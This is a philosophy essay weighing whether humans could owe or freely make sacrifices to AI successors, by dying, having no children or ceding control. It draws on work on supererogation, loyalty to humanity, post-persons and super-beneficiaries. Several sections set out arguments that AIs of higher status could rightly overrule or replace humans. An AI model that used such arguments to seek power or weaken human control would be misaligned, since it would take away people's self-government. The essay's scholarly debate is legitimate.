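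Overvold proposed that a person's welfare depends only on her desires for things that could not happen unless she existed. The AI civilisation can flourish without Clara, so on his view her wish for it to flourish does not bear on her welfare. Her wishes to see her friends and finish her novel do, and death would frustrate them. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, thinks this excludes too much. If a fan's dearest wish is for her team to win tonight, and it does, something has gone well for her, although the team could have won without her.

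Heathwood solves the puzzle by counting desires over a whole life, instead of asking which life a person prefers when she chooses. If the father had lived, he would have occasionally felt guilty about his sons' education, got over it, and had a long and satisfying life. That life would have been better for him, although he preferred to die. Clara too would probably have had decades of friendship and work, with some regret about the land she was taking up, and she loses those decades even if she gives them up gladly.

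She would lose nothing only if regret spoiled the rest of her life. Heathwood accepts that if a man would feel so guilty about not giving to charity that he is better off giving, his gift is not literally a sacrifice, though he may still deserve praise for it.

Suppose that Clara instead goes on living but has no children. Her loss is harder to see, because she can enjoy the AI civilisation's success every day, but people who have no children can lose more than they ever feel. Heathwood discusses a similar case, in which Alice spends a Friday night helping at a soup kitchen instead of going dancing. She may have little desire to dance while she is there, but we should compare her evening with the one she would have had, when she would have wanted to hear the next song and to go on dancing with her partner. In the same way, we should compare the childless Clara with the mother she would have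 become, who would have wanted a thousand things for her daughter and got many of them.

### Whether cost makes giving way optional

Benn (2017), in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, thinks that cost explains what it means to go beyond duty. If you promise to visit a friend in hospital and go on Tuesday in jeans, you have done nothing extra, even though nobody required you to choose Tuesday or jeans. Giving someone £200 when you promised her £100 does go beyond duty, in Benn's view because you could have kept your promise at less cost. She calls the least costly permissible act the bare minimum, and she calls a permissible act optional if it costs more than the bare minimum or risks costing more.

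The reference to risk matters because people who cede control may come to no harm. A woman who jumps onto a railway line to save a stranger is a hero even if she is unhurt. Overvold held that nobody makes a sacrifice unless the loss actually occurs. Benn replies that an act can go beyond duty because of what the person risks, whether or not it counts as a sacrifice.

Horgan and Timmons believe that a kindness can go beyond duty without costing anything. Benn tests this with another story about Olivia and Mary. Olivia finds a baseball ticket she cannot use and then meets Mary. She can give Mary the ticket or drop it in a bin, and it makes no difference to her which she does. Benn thinks that giving Mary the ticket would be good but not supererogatory. By the same reasoning, someone who let the AI civilisation have a stretch of desert that was useless to her would not be doing anything heroic.

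This theory gives the defenders of humanity only limited support. Benn establishes which acts are permissible before sorting them by the sacrifice they involve, and she allows that duty might require enormous sacrifices. She can explain why leaving the Earth would be more than the minimum if humans are permitted to keep it, but she does not show that they are.

Rawls makes the stronger claim that the sacrifice itself releases people from a duty. Archer says the principle behind this claim is that if a better act would require no more sacrifice from you than a worse one, you may not do the worse one. He objects that this penalizes people for being good-natured. A Londoner known as the Free Help Guy, who offers strangers his help over the internet, has helped a man find his estranged father and says he benefits from the work more than anyone else. Archer contrasts him with an imaginary No Help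 Nigel, who finds helping people more boring than watching daytime television. Under the principle, the Free Help Guy must spend his free afternoons helping people while Nigel may watch television, merely because the Free Help Guy is kinder.

Archer concludes that duty is limited by people's need for room to choose and pursue their own projects, rather than by how much they would have to give up. These projects need not be the best ones, even for the people who choose them, so it would have been permissible for the Free Help Guy to collect stamps instead.

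Benn counts what people give up by doing good, but does not subtract the pleasure they take in doing it. To find out what a volunteer gives up by spending an afternoon at a soup kitchen, we should imagine someone with the same tastes in music and football but only the minimum of concern for others. That person would be giving something up by spending the afternoon there, so the volunteer is too, however happy he is to be there. The same reasoning helps with the AI researcher who told Vox he was okay with human extinction. His enthusiasm for AI successors does not make his own life worth any less, so he would give up as much by dying as anyone else of his age and prospects.

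The two theories have different implications for a woman who has never wanted children, for reasons unrelated to AI. If only the sacrifice involved could release people from a duty to give way, she would have to stay childless, which she will probably do anyway. But suppose she becomes pregnant by accident and decides to have the baby, although she still expects her life would go slightly better without one. According to the principle that Archer rejects, she has done wrong, because she passed up the better act when it would have required no sacrifice from her. Few people would agree that she had wronged a civilisation that was already doing well. Archer's explanation fits better, since whether to become a mother is a choice about what kind of life she leads.

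Archer's theory is less convincing about whether her childlessness would be a gift. He requires only that a supererogatory act be optional and better than the minimum. On this view, if the AI civilisation benefits whenever a human is not born, childless people who have never heard of AI go beyond their duty. Benn's theory avoids this result, because a woman who does not want children and has none has chosen her least burdensome option. It seems best to follow Archer on why people may refuse to give way, and Benn on what counts as more than the minimum.

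### Death, childlessness and lost control

A person who accepts death cannot undo the choice afterwards. How much they give up depends mostly on their age and health. A woman of 25 might lose 60 years of life, and a man of 90 with a failing heart might lose one.

How much people would give up by not having children varies more, and not only with age. Some couples would give up what they most want in life, while others would gain sleep and money. People can make up for some of the loss, for instance by teaching or helping to raise a niece. They can also give the AI civilisation part of what it would like by having one child instead of three, and they can change their minds while they are still fertile.

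The loss of control is harder to measure. One vote among millions hardly affects the voter's life, so each voter would seem to give up very little, but together voters would give up their power to correct a mistake. If the AI successors were generous, as in Moravec's comfortable retirement, people might be better off overall and so have sacrificed nothing by Archer's main definition. They would still have lost something in Carbonell's sense, because being provided for would not replace their self-government.

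People who do not resist lose nothing at the time. They pay whatever follows.

An exemption based on how much a person would lose therefore protects people most against a duty to die and least against a duty to cede control, because each person can expect to lose so little by giving up a vote. But people who have ceded control may be unable to refuse the other losses later. A sensible exemption would have to count that risk, as Benn does, and consider what voters lose together as well as what each loses alone.

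### Whether the last generation could live in comfort

Each person also loses more by having no children if everyone else has none. This matters for Shiller's argument, which depends on the sacrifice being small. Shiller expects the last humans to be content with one another and their artificial children.

Scheffler gave a reason to doubt this in 2013, years after his work on the prerogative. Danaher retells Scheffler's two thought experiments in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. In the first, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that 30 days after your death something like an asteroid will destroy all human life. Scheffler expects that knowing this would take away the point of much of what you do. A researcher might see little reason to look for a cancer cure that nobody would live to use, and an artist might feel the same about painting for people who will never exist.

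In Scheffler's second case, everyone now alive will live out a normal life, but the human race has become infertile. You would therefore not be grieving for children and friends killed in a disaster, as you might be in the first case. Scheffler thinks people would still despair. He infers that we depend on strangers who are not yet born, because we think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations.

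The infertile world is close to what Shiller recommends. If Scheffler is right, the last generation might find that their work no longer mattered to them, even if they had plenty of food and good company.

This is a prediction about how people would feel, and Danaher admits that it will not persuade readers who do not share the reaction. A good dinner or a walk with the dog would be as pleasant as ever. It also matters that Shiller's last generation would have chosen their situation, since a couple who decide to close their shop feel differently from a couple whose shop has burned down. But that choice would not give the cancer researcher any future patients to help.

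Danaher replies more directly that the next generation need not be human. He argues that we want those who come after us to care about roughly what we care about and to carry on our science, our art and our efforts to reduce suffering. Scheffler's second case suggests that they need not be our own descendants, and Danaher sees no reason they must share our genes. Artificial offspring might even do better, since they could work without getting tired or ill. They could also survive long journeys through space, so our projects might outlast the Earth.

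Danaher tests this by repeating the first thought experiment with artificial beings in place of humans. Suppose the next generation will consist entirely of machines who share our hopes, and a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all 30 days after you die. He thinks this would disturb us as much as the original case, and that we could therefore care as much about their future as about a human one.

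Even if he is right about that, the last humans could still have lost something. A widower who remarries may come to love his second wife as much as his first, but he still lost something when the first one died. Danaher does not need to deny this, because he suggests that humans could have biological and artificial offspring side by side.

His reply also depends on the successors being like us. He says that their abilities should be at most slightly beyond the human range, because very different creatures might not care about our projects. But the successionists' case rests on the successors being much better off than we are, and some of the differences that would make them better off would also make our work useless to them. A mathematician in the last generation could expect the AI civilisation to build on her theorems. An oncologist could not expect it to use his drugs, because its members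 would not get cancer, and a novelist could not be sure that it would enjoy stories about ageing and divorce.

So Shiller's clause about the sacrifice being small may hold for only some of the last generation. This matters to his conclusion because he argues for ending the whole species, not just for volunteers to have no children. A large sacrifice also gives people a reason to refuse, and that reason grows stronger as more of their neighbours give way.

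### Duties to oneself

People are permitted to refuse to give way partly because they would lose so much. But giving way would still be wrong if they have a duty to stay, and some philosophers believe that people owe such a duty to themselves.

Immanuel Kant held that a person who kills himself treats his own life as a mere means to some end. He also distinguished things that have a price, and so can be exchanged for something of equal value, from persons, who have a dignity and no equivalent. Yet in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he asked whether the Roman Marcus Curtius had committed self-murder or acted heroically, and he did not answer. According to legend, Curtius rode his horse into a chasm because only this would save his city.

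Urmson's soldier is as hard a case for Kant as Curtius is. Anyone who thinks the soldier acted well must believe that people may sometimes give their lives for others. But the peaceful AI civilisation does not need saving. Someone who died for it would be exchanging her life for greater welfare among beings who were already happy, which looks much more like putting a price on herself. A Kantian could therefore admire the soldier and still forbid people to accept death for AI successors. The prohibition would not cover childlessness, since nobody treats herself as a means merely by not having children.

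The best reply is that nobody can owe herself a binding duty. If I owe you £10, you can let me off. The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that if I owed myself something, I could let myself off whenever I liked, and a duty I can cancel at will is not a duty. Kantians answer that I owe respect to the humanity in me and have no authority to waive that duty. People who do not already accept Kant's view of persons will probably find Singer more persuasive.

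Kant also condemned servility, and wrote that someone who makes himself a worm cannot complain if people step on him. Thomas Hill developed the idea in "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973). He describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves house whenever he likes, because she believes that a wife's proper role is to serve. Hill faults her for not understanding, or not properly valuing, her standing as her husband's equal. A woman who knew she had an equal say and gave way out of love would not be servile.

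Hill's objection applies better to some successionists than to others. A successionist who would hand over the Earth because he finds human beings disgusting, or thinks mere humans have no business running their own affairs, resembles the deferential wife in Hill's example, but one who believes humans are fully entitled to the Earth and decides to give it away does not. Any of the four forms could therefore be servile or not, depending on the reason for giving way.

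Ceding control is the most doubtful of these sacrifices. Kant thought a person could not contract away all his freedom, because he would then no longer be someone a contract could bind. People who permanently surrendered every right to the AI civilisation would be doing something similar. Moravec's pensioners would not, because they keep the vote and could still object, and expect an answer, if they later felt the machines were treating them badly.

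### What the living owe the dead

Even people who refuse to respect themselves may owe something to their ancestors. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue that humans would do wrong by causing their own extinction, even if everyone agreed to it. Earlier generations gave up life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard think such a sacrifice gives its beneficiaries a duty to make as much of it as they can.

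Finneron-Burns (2022), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. Suppose a soldier died in 1944 so that his children could live in freedom, and they did. He got what he died for, and nothing we do now can take it away. If he also died for everyone who would ever live, extinction prevents some of the benefit, but only if people benefit from being brought into existence. Finneron-Burns objects that Kaczmarek and Beard do not support this assumption.

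Kaczmarek and Beard's argument could also support giving way to AI successors, though they would not want it to. Suppose the living must get as much value as possible from what the dead gave them, and AI successors would do more with medicine, mathematics and peace than humans ever could. The living might then honour the dead best by handing everything over. To avoid this conclusion, Kaczmarek and Beard would have to say the sacrifices were for human posterity in particular. That is probably true of the soldier, who was thinking of his children, but less obviously true of an astronomer who ruined her eyesight to map the stars.

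A related thought is that humanity has work to finish. Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished. But something can be a shame without being wrong, and a successor can finish someone else's work. Finneron-Burns discusses Bruce Tonn's idea of "Unfinished Business" in *‘Humanity’*, and Tonn himself suggests that future artificial beings could deserve the same moral consideration as future humans.

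If there is a duty to the dead, it forbids humanity as a whole to accept death or to stop having children. A single volunteer or a childless couple does not break it, because others will go on enjoying what the dead provided. The duty may also count against ceding control. Many people died so that their descendants could govern themselves, and a generation that gave up the vote would undo their work more directly than one that merely had fewer children. But the people who won us the right to decide our own future presumably meant us to use it, and a free people could use it to cede control.

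### People who depend on the giver

The claims of living dependants are much harder to dismiss. If a father accepts death for the AI civilisation, he leaves his six-year-old daughter fatherless so that already comfortable beings can be more comfortable. Most of us would call that a betrayal. He is like the soldier who alone could have stopped the second explosion.

This duty is not absolute. Archer notes that many of the people who hid Jews from the Nazis risked their families' lives as well as their own, and we still admire them. But the people they hid would probably have died without their help. The AI civilisation would survive easily without the father's land, so its claim on him is far weaker.

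A defender of giving way can reply that such duties end. The girl will grow up, and her father could volunteer in 20 years. He might also find a guardian, and the AI civilisation could perhaps supply tireless nurses and excellent teachers. A good guardian would do much to meet the girl's needs, but she would still lose her father, and as with Messi's family, nothing else would replace him. The duty therefore forbids some people to accept death and requires others to wait, but it leaves a widower of 80 with grown-up children largely free to volunteer.

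A childless couple has no child to neglect, but if nobody had children, the last generation would grow old with no younger people to care for them. Shiller's last humans could rely on their artificial children for this care. They would need very good grounds for that confidence while they were still able to have human children.

Ceding control raises the same worry sooner. For example, a mother whose adult son is severely disabled may count on courts and public money, which she helps to maintain by voting, to protect him after her death. If she and her fellow citizens gave up control without a guarantee, or failed to resist AI successors who might not look after him, they would be giving away his protection along with their own. A duty to dependants would forbid both forms until someone reliable had taken over the care.

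### Loyalty to humanity

Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over silicon minds. Bernard Williams had already answered this charge in his essay "The Human Prejudice", and *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains and defends his answer. Williams agreed that the universe does not care about human beings, but he thought this did not matter, because human beings care about one another and "It's a human being" is a reason we already act on every day.

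Critics say that we should value something less arbitrary than being human, such as rationality or the capacity to suffer. Williams asked why those properties should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human counts for the same reason. If they are supposed to be better no matter who is judging, the critics are assuming that the universe has preferences after all. The same question applies to Faggella's view that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe.

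Williams imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who arrive and conclude that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices or even us. He suspected that people who value only rationality or welfare might have to collaborate with the aliens. Others could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a stronger one that meant to absorb it.

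Peter Singer accepted the conclusion that Williams found absurd. Grau quotes him as saying that if removing our species were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the instinct to side with our own tribe. Julian Savulescu replied that humans could resist out of self-interest, but conceded that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest does not answer Williams, who wanted to know whether resistance could be morally justified.

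The peaceful-AI case does not meet the condition in Singer's reply. Humans make nobody miserable by staying, and they do nobody an injustice unless the successors have a right to the Earth. As a utilitarian, Singer would presumably still count the happiness that humans prevent by staying. But he can no longer appeal to the principle that loyalty is no excuse for causing suffering, which is what makes his answer sound courageous.

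Loyalty to humanity might forbid some ways of giving way and permit others. Williams was defending people who resist an invader, but the peaceful AI civilisation has not invaded. Grau claims only that being human can matter morally, and does not try to settle when or how much. That is enough to support people who want to stay, but stopping others from leaving would require a stronger argument. We do not usually call emigrants or childless citizens traitors to their country, but we do call someone a traitor if he opens the city gates to a foreign army at night. By this standard, loyalty would permit a volunteer to accept death or to have no children, but would forbid a small group of officials or engineers to cede control on everyone's behalf. It would also forbid people to stand aside while AI successors took power by force.

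Who belongs to humanity also matters. Savulescu argued that species cannot be important, because we would hardly mind discovering that half the population was made of silicon. Grau replies that we would still regard those people as human, since the everyday idea of a human being does not depend on chemistry. Successionists could use this reply to argue that if AI beings had grown up among us and shared our lives, we might come to count them as our own, and leaving them the Earth would then be no more disloyal than leaving it to our grandchildren.

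Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that humanity would end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we do. Part of her reason, taken from Williams, is that it matters to us that members of our own kind do these things. She also thinks humanity could end while some humans were still alive, if too few remained to carry on a culture, or if they became so dependent on technology that they lost their intelligence. By this definition, humanity might not survive in the small communities that Shiller would preserve, or in the retirement that Moravec describes if it lasted too long.

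If everyone died or had no children, or if ceding control slowly reduced people to pets, anyone loyal to humanity in Finneron-Burns's sense would have reason to mourn. It is less certain that they would have broken a duty, because loyal people sometimes decide together to end what they love. For example, the monks of a dwindling monastery may vote to close it and give the buildings to a school, and they do not betray the monastery provided the decision was theirs to make.

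## Whether AI successors would benefit

A sacrifice for others needs a beneficiary, a being it is meant to help. When monks give their buildings to a school, they help its pupils. If they demolished the monastery in the hope that someone would one day found a school on the site, it would be harder to say whom they had helped. Successionists have different beneficiaries in mind. Some are thinking of AIs that already exist and could use what humans hold. Others want to make room for AIs that would not otherwise exist, or want the universe to contain as much value as possible, whoever enjoys it.

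The case of the peaceful AI civilisation combines benefits to its present members with benefits to future ones. The present members would be better off with more land and energy. But the calculation that made the loss from refusing look so large included ten billion additional successors, none of whom exists yet.

### Helping someone, or no one in particular

Giving way is most like the soldier's sacrifice when it helps AIs that already exist. Such AIs might need help badly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain that a company may have a commercial reason to frequently delete old digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. Many minds could then die young even though they were able to live for a very long time. A woman who gives up her electricity to keep one of them running can do so out of concern for that particular mind, which would satisfy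 Heyd's condition of an altruistic intention.

She also meets the definition Benn proposed in 2023, which measures the good of an act relative to a particular beneficiary, so the world as a whole need not gain. Someone who gave up her remaining 50 years so that an AI could gain ten would have made an extraordinary gift, even though the total number of years fell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same allowance for extreme self-sacrifice. A successionist who can identify a real beneficiary therefore does not have to prove that the world would be better without humans.

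It is much harder to make a gift to an AI that does not exist. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people" (quoted by Shulman and Bostrom). If he is right, nobody has a moral reason to make room for happy AIs that do not yet exist. Fabiano (2024), in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests*, makes the milder claim that until an enhanced being called supra-John exists, the wonderful life he might lead gives us only an impersonal reason to create him.

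Heyd and Benn would probably disagree about such a case. Someone who died to make room for new AIs could wish them well, just as a couple hoping for a daughter can already wish her well, and that may be enough for an altruistic intention. But Benn's definition also requires the act to be better for the beneficiary. The sacrifice meets this condition only if coming into existence can be better for someone than never existing. Finneron-Burns objected that Kaczmarek and Beard had left this assumption unsupported.

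Few people accept Narveson's slogan without qualification. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, a strict version would also imply that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. A milder view gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. On that view, making room for new AIs could be good without being a favour to them. It could still be a favour to the AIs that exist now, if they want descendants as much as many humans do. Similarly, a neighbour who gives a couple land for a bigger house is generous to the couple, even if the space is for children they have not yet conceived.

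Someone who gives way simply to increase value in the universe benefits no one in particular, so by Benn's definition the act does not go beyond duty. Christian writers might have been more sympathetic, since their standard examples of supererogation, according to the encyclopedia, included piety and chastity, whereas most modern definitions focus on helping other people. Dying for this reason is more like a monk's vow than a soldier's leap onto a grenade. People who share the ideal may admire the act, but those who do not cannot point to anyone it makes better off.

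### What one machine could gain

Successionists could avoid these difficulties if existing AIs could make good use of everything humans gave up. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined such a being, a "utility monster" that gets far more happiness from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. He thought utilitarianism must be wrong because it seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom find the name insulting and instead use "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

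They argue that digital minds could reach this level in several ways, including faster experience and more intense pleasure. Computer chips already switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so with enough hardware a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Natural selection may have given animals stronger pains than pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having offspring, while no single meal brings a comparable gain. A designer could correct this imbalance.

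Both changes could benefit an AI that already exists, so Narveson's slogan does not count against them. Copying is different, because it produces new minds and leaves the original no better off. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a forum post, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse copying with changes that benefit an existing mind. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first item on their list of ways to make one is the ease of producing digital minds in large numbers. A trillion contented copies are separate individuals, each of whom may have only an ordinary claim on us.

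Some efficient minds would hardly need our help. Shulman and Bostrom mention a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. If well-being is only the satisfaction of preferences, this mind already has an excellent life without humans giving way to it.

An AI that thinks very fast poses a more serious problem for people who want to stay. Comparing claims one at a time protects a woman who would lose 50 years of life when each successor would gain only two, but not when a single AI could use her share of the Earth's energy to gain a thousand years of experience every year. She would then need another defence, such as a limit on what people must give up to improve lives that are already comfortable.

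### Beings who might count for more than people

The discussion so far has given a year of an AI's happiness the same weight as a year of a human's. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that there could be post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons. Moral status is how much a being matters in its own right, and most people think a person has more of it than a sheep. Agar mainly discusses enhanced humans, but his argument depends on mental capacities, which AI successors might have too.

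He is replying to Allen Buchanan, who doubts that any moral status is higher than ours. Buchanan thinks a being is a person if it can reason about what to do and take part in practices of mutual accountability. In Buchanan's view, reasoning better beyond that threshold does not raise a person's status, so a judge has the same status as a man who cannot follow the judge's arguments.

Agar answers that there could be another threshold much further up. A language school puts students with somewhat different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but moves a student who improves enough to the advanced class. Likewise, all humans might belong to the same class, and there could still be a higher one.

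Buchanan also complains that nobody can describe the higher status. Agar thinks we should expect this. He argues that properly understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem means being able to write out the main steps of the proof. Properly understanding the reasoning of post-persons would likewise mean reasoning as they do, which would make us post-persons ourselves. He suggests asking what much cleverer beings would conclude, and deferring to them as a student defers to a mathematician who says that 0.999 recurring equals 1. He predicts that they would recognise a higher status, because we already know of three levels, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons. He thinks the levels are unlikely to stop with us, since practical reasoning can improve without limit.

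Agar next considers what post-persons could do to us. Jeff McMahan holds that people may kill innocent persons in what he calls a supreme emergency, for instance by sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear power station to save a town. Agar adds the idea of a supreme opportunity, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. We do not allow lethal experiments on people, even for a wonderful new drug, but we do allow them on monkeys.

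Agar considers two explanations of why people have this protection. One is that they can reason, in which case they would keep it whoever else existed. The other is that nobody involved has a higher status, in which case they would lose it when post-persons arrived. He prefers the second because it fits our other practices, such as feeding carrots to rabbits and experimenting on monkeys to treat human patients.

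### Whether giving way would still be optional

The members of the peaceful AI civilisation are already doing well, so they face an opportunity rather than an emergency. This difference supported a limit on what humans must give up. But if Agar is right and the successors are post-persons, they might be entitled to sacrifice humans merely to make good lives better. Humans would then have grounds for complaint only against whoever created the successors.

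Even so, someone who is liable to be sacrificed does not necessarily have a duty to volunteer. A fire brigade is allowed to pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. The owner does not have to help, though he probably is not allowed to block the crew. If humans were in his position, they might have no duty to accept death or stop having children, but might have a duty not to resist.

In *Supererogation and Duty* (2023), Frances Kamm considers how accepting a large cost can go beyond duty even when others may permissibly impose it. But an owner who opens his gate to a crew gives up little if they would have broken it down anyway. Similarly, humans could make a real sacrifice only because the AI civilisation refuses to use force.

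That refusal would not release them from a duty if the successors' interests weighed enough. Shelly Kagan, whose view Shulman and Bostrom report, thinks we should multiply the importance of an interest by the status of the being that has it. On the earlier figures, a woman who refuses to die withholds about 63 successor life-years, and with a prerogative of 1,000 she may withhold up to 50,000. She would reach that limit if a year of a successor's life counted as much as 800 human years, and at any higher status she would be wrong to refuse. She would have even less protection if we compared claims one at a time, because her 50 years would no longer outweigh a successor's two once each successor year counted for more than 25 human years.

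The answer to successionism depends partly on whether post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, are possible and how much more they would count. In the peaceful-AI case, the evidence shows only that the successors are better off than we are. Being better off does not give them a higher moral status, just as a happy woman does not have a higher moral status than her gloomy brother.

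*We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own* (Rakić 2015) lists Michael Hauskeller, and arguably David Wasserman, among the critics who think post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than ours, are unlikely but not undesirable. One reason for doubt is that moral status may be just shorthand for capacities that matter. We give rocks no status because nothing we do can hurt them. To show that post-persons rank above us, someone would have to name a capacity that makes wronging them worse than wronging us, and Agar says we cannot fully understand any such capacity.

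There is also reason to distrust the comparison with mathematics. A mathematician can usually take a doubtful student through a proof, but by Agar's own account post-persons could not take us through their reasoning. They would also gain if we accepted their conclusion. A patient may still trust a surgeon whose reasoning she cannot follow, but she should be more careful if he would receive the kidney he proposes to remove.

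Other critics think Agar is too cautious. Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, finds it easy to imagine beings with interests we lack, for example because they were telepathic or lived for hundreds of centuries. He thinks even Buchanan's standard could rise. Children can reason to some extent, but we do not treat them as full participants in moral argument. A creature that lived for 100,000 years might regard us as gadflies who cannot hold a thought long enough to reason. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further and argues that people who base moral status on respect must accept that radically enhanced persons would have a higher status.

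The example of children also suggests a reply to Sparrow. Adults may make decisions for children, but they may not perform lethal experiments on them to benefit other adults. AI successors who found our reasoning childish might therefore be justified in overruling us but not in sacrificing us, which would threaten human control of the Earth much more than human life.

### Three routes to superhuman standing

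Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, distinguishes three ways a being could matter more than a human. It could have much more of something that already gives us our standing, such as the capacity for pleasure, reasoning or friendship. But we do not think that people who feel stronger joys and sorrows deserve more consideration than calmer people. If having enough is what counts, AI successors with a great deal more would still be our equals. To matter more than we do, they would need either so much more that the difference became one of kind, or interests so strong that they deserved priority in practice despite having the same formal status. An AI with such interests would be a super-beneficiary, and it could have a strong claim on the Earth without being a post-person, a being with higher moral status than ours.

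The second route to higher moral standing is a capacity that humans lack. A sea turtle cannot understand cryptocurrency, and there may be something equally far beyond us that gives its possessor a higher standing. Schwitzgebel admits that he can describe this possibility only in the abstract. People who think that moral standing depends on one thing, such as the capacity to feel pleasure, can deny that such a capacity would raise it. Those who think that standing has several sources cannot be sure that humans have them all, but the mere possibility of a missing one is a poor reason for anyone to give up her life.

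The third route arises because AIs may be hard to count. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, wholly or in part. It is unclear whether such a being should count as one person, a hundred or something in between, so it is also unclear how many beings a sacrifice would help. If a man gave up his house to shelter a hundred AIs and they merged the next morning, he might have helped a hundred beings for one night or one being for much longer. Humans deciding whether to give way would need a rule for counting that the successors could not exploit by copying themselves just before the decision.

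### Beings we have not yet created

Agar concludes that we should not create post-persons. Their needs would take precedence over ours, but nobody is obliged to create them, and if we do not, those needs will never exist. He makes a good case for being careful about which AIs people build, but his advice is of no use once the AI civilisation exists.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, disputes even the advice. Agar infers from the mistreatment of laboratory monkeys that humans would be worse off if post-persons existed. But Agar also assumes that post-persons would treat us as morality requires, which is often not how people treat animals. If morality requires generous compensation, humans might end up no worse off overall.

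Douglas adds that good lives could justify creating post-persons even if humans lost by it. He imagines a godlike observer of a world that contains every sentient animal except persons. Adding persons would make the other animals' lives worse, but the persons would often have rich and fulfilling lives. It is not clear that the observer would be wrong to create them. Readers who agree have reason to doubt Narveson's slogan. However, the observer is deciding about other creatures' lives and gives up nothing, so the example does little to show that humans have a duty to make room for post-persons when humans themselves would lose by it.

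Rakić believes we have a duty to create post-persons, provided that they are morally enhanced and so always do what they believe is right. He expects them to spare us, partly out of gratitude. He argues that if they decided to end humanity anyway, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to continue, because they would be better judges than we are.

A being that always does what it believes is right may still be mistaken about what is right, so the argument also depends on Rakić's assumption that his post-persons judge better. Better judges can still be wrong, and it is a large step from admiring their judgement to having a duty to create them. Excellent judges might also conclude that humans were free to stay, as they presumably would if giving way really is optional.

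### Whether everyone would have to leave

Giving up everything is a more impressive sacrifice if giving up less would not achieve as much. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that digital minds need everything. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may also be more than 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything for humans.

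The 90 per cent is an informal estimate that rests on the expectation that digital minds will create astronomical wealth. If total resources grew 10,000-fold, 0.01 per cent of them would equal everything there is today, and humans could live at least as well as they do now. Without that growth, the same division would leave each of 8 billion people less than two square metres of the Earth's land, about the size of a bed. Sharing in the peaceful-AI case would therefore require a much larger human share, a much smaller human population or resources from space.

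Any benefit to AI successors would have to last. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds could multiply quickly, an equal basic income for every mind would soon fall below what a human needs to survive, and the new minds could outvote everyone else. They argue that if people could make babies every few minutes by tipping garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict the practice. Similar restrictions might be fair to digital minds. For example, a digital mind that copied itself might have to share its one vote with the copies.

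Most theories that judge outcomes by well-being do not support the view that sharing resources between humans and AIs is the best outcome rather than just a compromise. Suppose that the resources one happy human uses could support ten AIs, each a hundred times as happy. Replacing her with them would raise both total and average well-being. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off, also favours the replacement, because ten very happy lives still add more value than one ordinary happy life. If every such replacement makes the world better, then the best world has no humans.

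Group prioritarianism blocks this conclusion by giving priority to worse-off groups. The happier a group already is in total, the less value it adds by becoming happier still. If W is the total well-being of each group and g is a curve that rises ever more slowly, the value of the world is

V = g(W of the AIs) + g(W of the humans).

Suppose the value a group adds is the square root of its well-being, so that a group needs four times the well-being to add twice as much value. If AIs are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being, total value is highest when humans have about 0.1 per cent of the resources. Other ways of relating well-being to value give very different results.

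| Curve | Best human share if AIs are 1,000 times as efficient | Best human share if AIs are 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.9 (nearly a straight line) | 1 part in 10²⁷ | 1 part in 10³⁶ |
| Square root | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 50% |

With the square root and the higher efficiency, the theory happens to reproduce Shulman and Bostrom's division. If the curve is nearly a straight line, the human share would be too small to keep one person alive. The theory does not determine which curve is right, so it supports a human future only for people who already think that extra well-being adds much less value when a group is already very happy.

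The theory also depends on what counts as a group. If every individual is a group of one, it reduces to ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds form a single group, it becomes a standard theory that favours replacing humans. It can also favour the privileged, because a handful of very happy aristocrats may have less total well-being than an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Adding one mediocre life to the aristocracy could then be better than doubling the well-being of everyone in the enormous population.

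Even if group prioritarianism is correct, most humans can take little comfort from it. At today's standard of living, 0.1 per cent of the resources that humans now use would support only 8 million people. But it would change the position of the last people to leave, who seemed to be withholding an enormous benefit in the case where AI successors gain only if nearly everyone leaves. If the survival of a human group has this much value, volunteers would make the world better only until the population reached the right size, and further departures would make it worse.

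### When a sacrifice would be unnecessary

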